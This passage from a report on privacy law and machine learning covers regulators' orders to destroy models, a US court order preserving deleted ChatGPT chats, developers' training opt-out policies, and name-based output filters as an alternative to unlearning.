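In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also ordered Alipay to destroy a model. The commission found that the payment service Kakao Pay had sent data about some 40 million users to Alipay without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model for Apple that estimated whether customers would have enough money to pay. The commission also fined Kakao Pay and Apple.

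In an earlier Korean case, the start-up Scatter Lab trained a chatbot called Lee Luda on private messages that users had uploaded to its other apps, including one that analysed romantic relationships. After a public outcry in January 2021, the company promised to discard the chatbot's database and conversation model, but only once the commission had finished investigating. The commission fined it about 103 million won that April. During the investigation, the messages and the model were also evidence. An authority may therefore need a company to keep data and models that the company will later have to destroy.

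European authorities can also order a model erased, but none appears to have ordered a whole AI model destroyed because of the personal data used to train it. The closest cases concern Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of face images from the web to build a search engine for police. In late 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave it two months to stop collecting the data of people in France and delete what it held. Clearview didn't respond. The CNIL fined it €20 million in 2022 and a further €5.2 million in 2023 because it had sent no proof of compliance. The CNIL couldn't get proof of deletion even though Clearview's face embeddings are separate database entries, which can be deleted without unlearning.

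The cases offer little evidence about how an authority would treat a serious proposal to unlearn. All of the destroyed models were trained on data that the company had obtained or used unlawfully, often on a large scale. Removing one woman's data from a lawfully trained diabetes model is a much smaller task. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, propose matching the remedy to the harm, so that an authority could require targeted unlearning in some cases and destruction of the whole model in others. They also warn against letting an incomplete technical fix replace accountability. To adopt this approach, authorities would have to rewrite definitions like the one in the Everalbum settlement and ask for more than a sworn statement.

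### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can also make a company keep data that its users want deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that the chatbot reproduced their work. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

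On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, so the order also covered chats that users had deleted up to a month earlier but OpenAI had not yet removed. It applied to the free version of ChatGPT, most paid subscriptions and much of the data from developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software. It did not apply to the versions for large businesses and universities, or to data from developers who had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing.

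OpenAI objected that keeping deleted chats broke its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The court also turned down ChatGPT users who asked to join the case to protect their privacy. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended by agreement between the two sides on 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI then returned to its 30-day deletion rule. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order and continue preserving chats from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

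A court's order to preserve evidence differs from a company's decision to keep records for unlearning in several ways:

| | Keeping chats for the lawsuit | Keeping records for unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A court | The company |
| Who is meant to benefit | The publishers suing OpenAI | The person who asked for erasure |
| What happens to the data | Lawyers may examine it as evidence | The company computes with it to change the model |
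| When it ends | When the court or the parties agree | When the unlearning run ends |
| Effect on the model | None | Removes the person's influence, if the method works |

Under the GDPR, an American court order doesn't count by itself as a legal obligation, so a company would have to argue that it needs the evidence for legal claims.

The case also shows two practical risks of keeping records longer than necessary. A hold with no end date can last much longer than anyone expected, and data that still exists can be used for other purposes. If the health app was keeping the woman's record until an unlearning run in April and somebody sued in March, a court could order the company to preserve the record, and the company would have to postpone the deletion it had promised her. If it had deleted her record in January, it would have nothing of hers left to preserve except the model.

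### How developers answer requests about models

Developers' published policies mostly promise to leave a person's data out of future training. LinkedIn tells users that opting out does not affect training already done. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users for permission to train on their chats. It said that if a user later withdrew permission, it would exclude their stored chats from future training runs, but their data would remain in models already trained and in runs already under way. It also said it would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they refused, though users can delete a chat sooner.

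These policies are clear about what a person gets, which depends on when they ask. Someone who withdraws the day before a training run starts is left out of the new model, but a request made a day later may not take effect until the model after that.

OpenAI has offered a form for requesting the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers. It asks people to include the prompts that produced the data, much as the CNIL recommends. OpenAI says it weighs these requests against the public's freedom of expression and information. In its privacy policy, it warns that it may be unable to correct a false statement about someone because of how its models work, and offers to remove the statement from the output instead.

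Blocking answers instead of erasing data can hide more than the disputed information. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a public figure who wanted his date of birth corrected because ChatGPT kept getting it wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was David Mayer, which OpenAI soon unblocked, saying a tool had flagged it by mistake. Another was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. The interruptions suggested a filter on the model's output, because the model began answering normally before something cut it off.

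The company has to keep each name on such a filter's list for as long as the model stays in use, possibly years after deleting the person's other records. Hashing the names would give little protection, because common names are easy to guess. In 2024, users found the blocked names without access to the list by typing names into the chat window, and then speculated publicly about why each person was blocked.

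Names are also poor identifiers because people share them. A filter that blocks one David Mayer blocks all of them, including those who want ChatGPT's help with their own CVs. To tell them apart, the company would have to store more details, such as an employer or home town, which would make the suppression list more like the record it replaced. The filter may also miss a misspelled name or an answer that describes the person without using the name. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

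A suppression list is still much smaller than a forget set. For a chatbot, the company may need to keep only a person's name instead of years of their messages, and it can add the name on the day of the request. The filter is less useful for the diabetes model, which never outputs names to match against the list.

Hutson and colleagues recommend exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests and lighter filters for everyday safety. Developers' published policies include a version of these filters, but no large developer appears to promise to unlearn one person's data from a model already in use.
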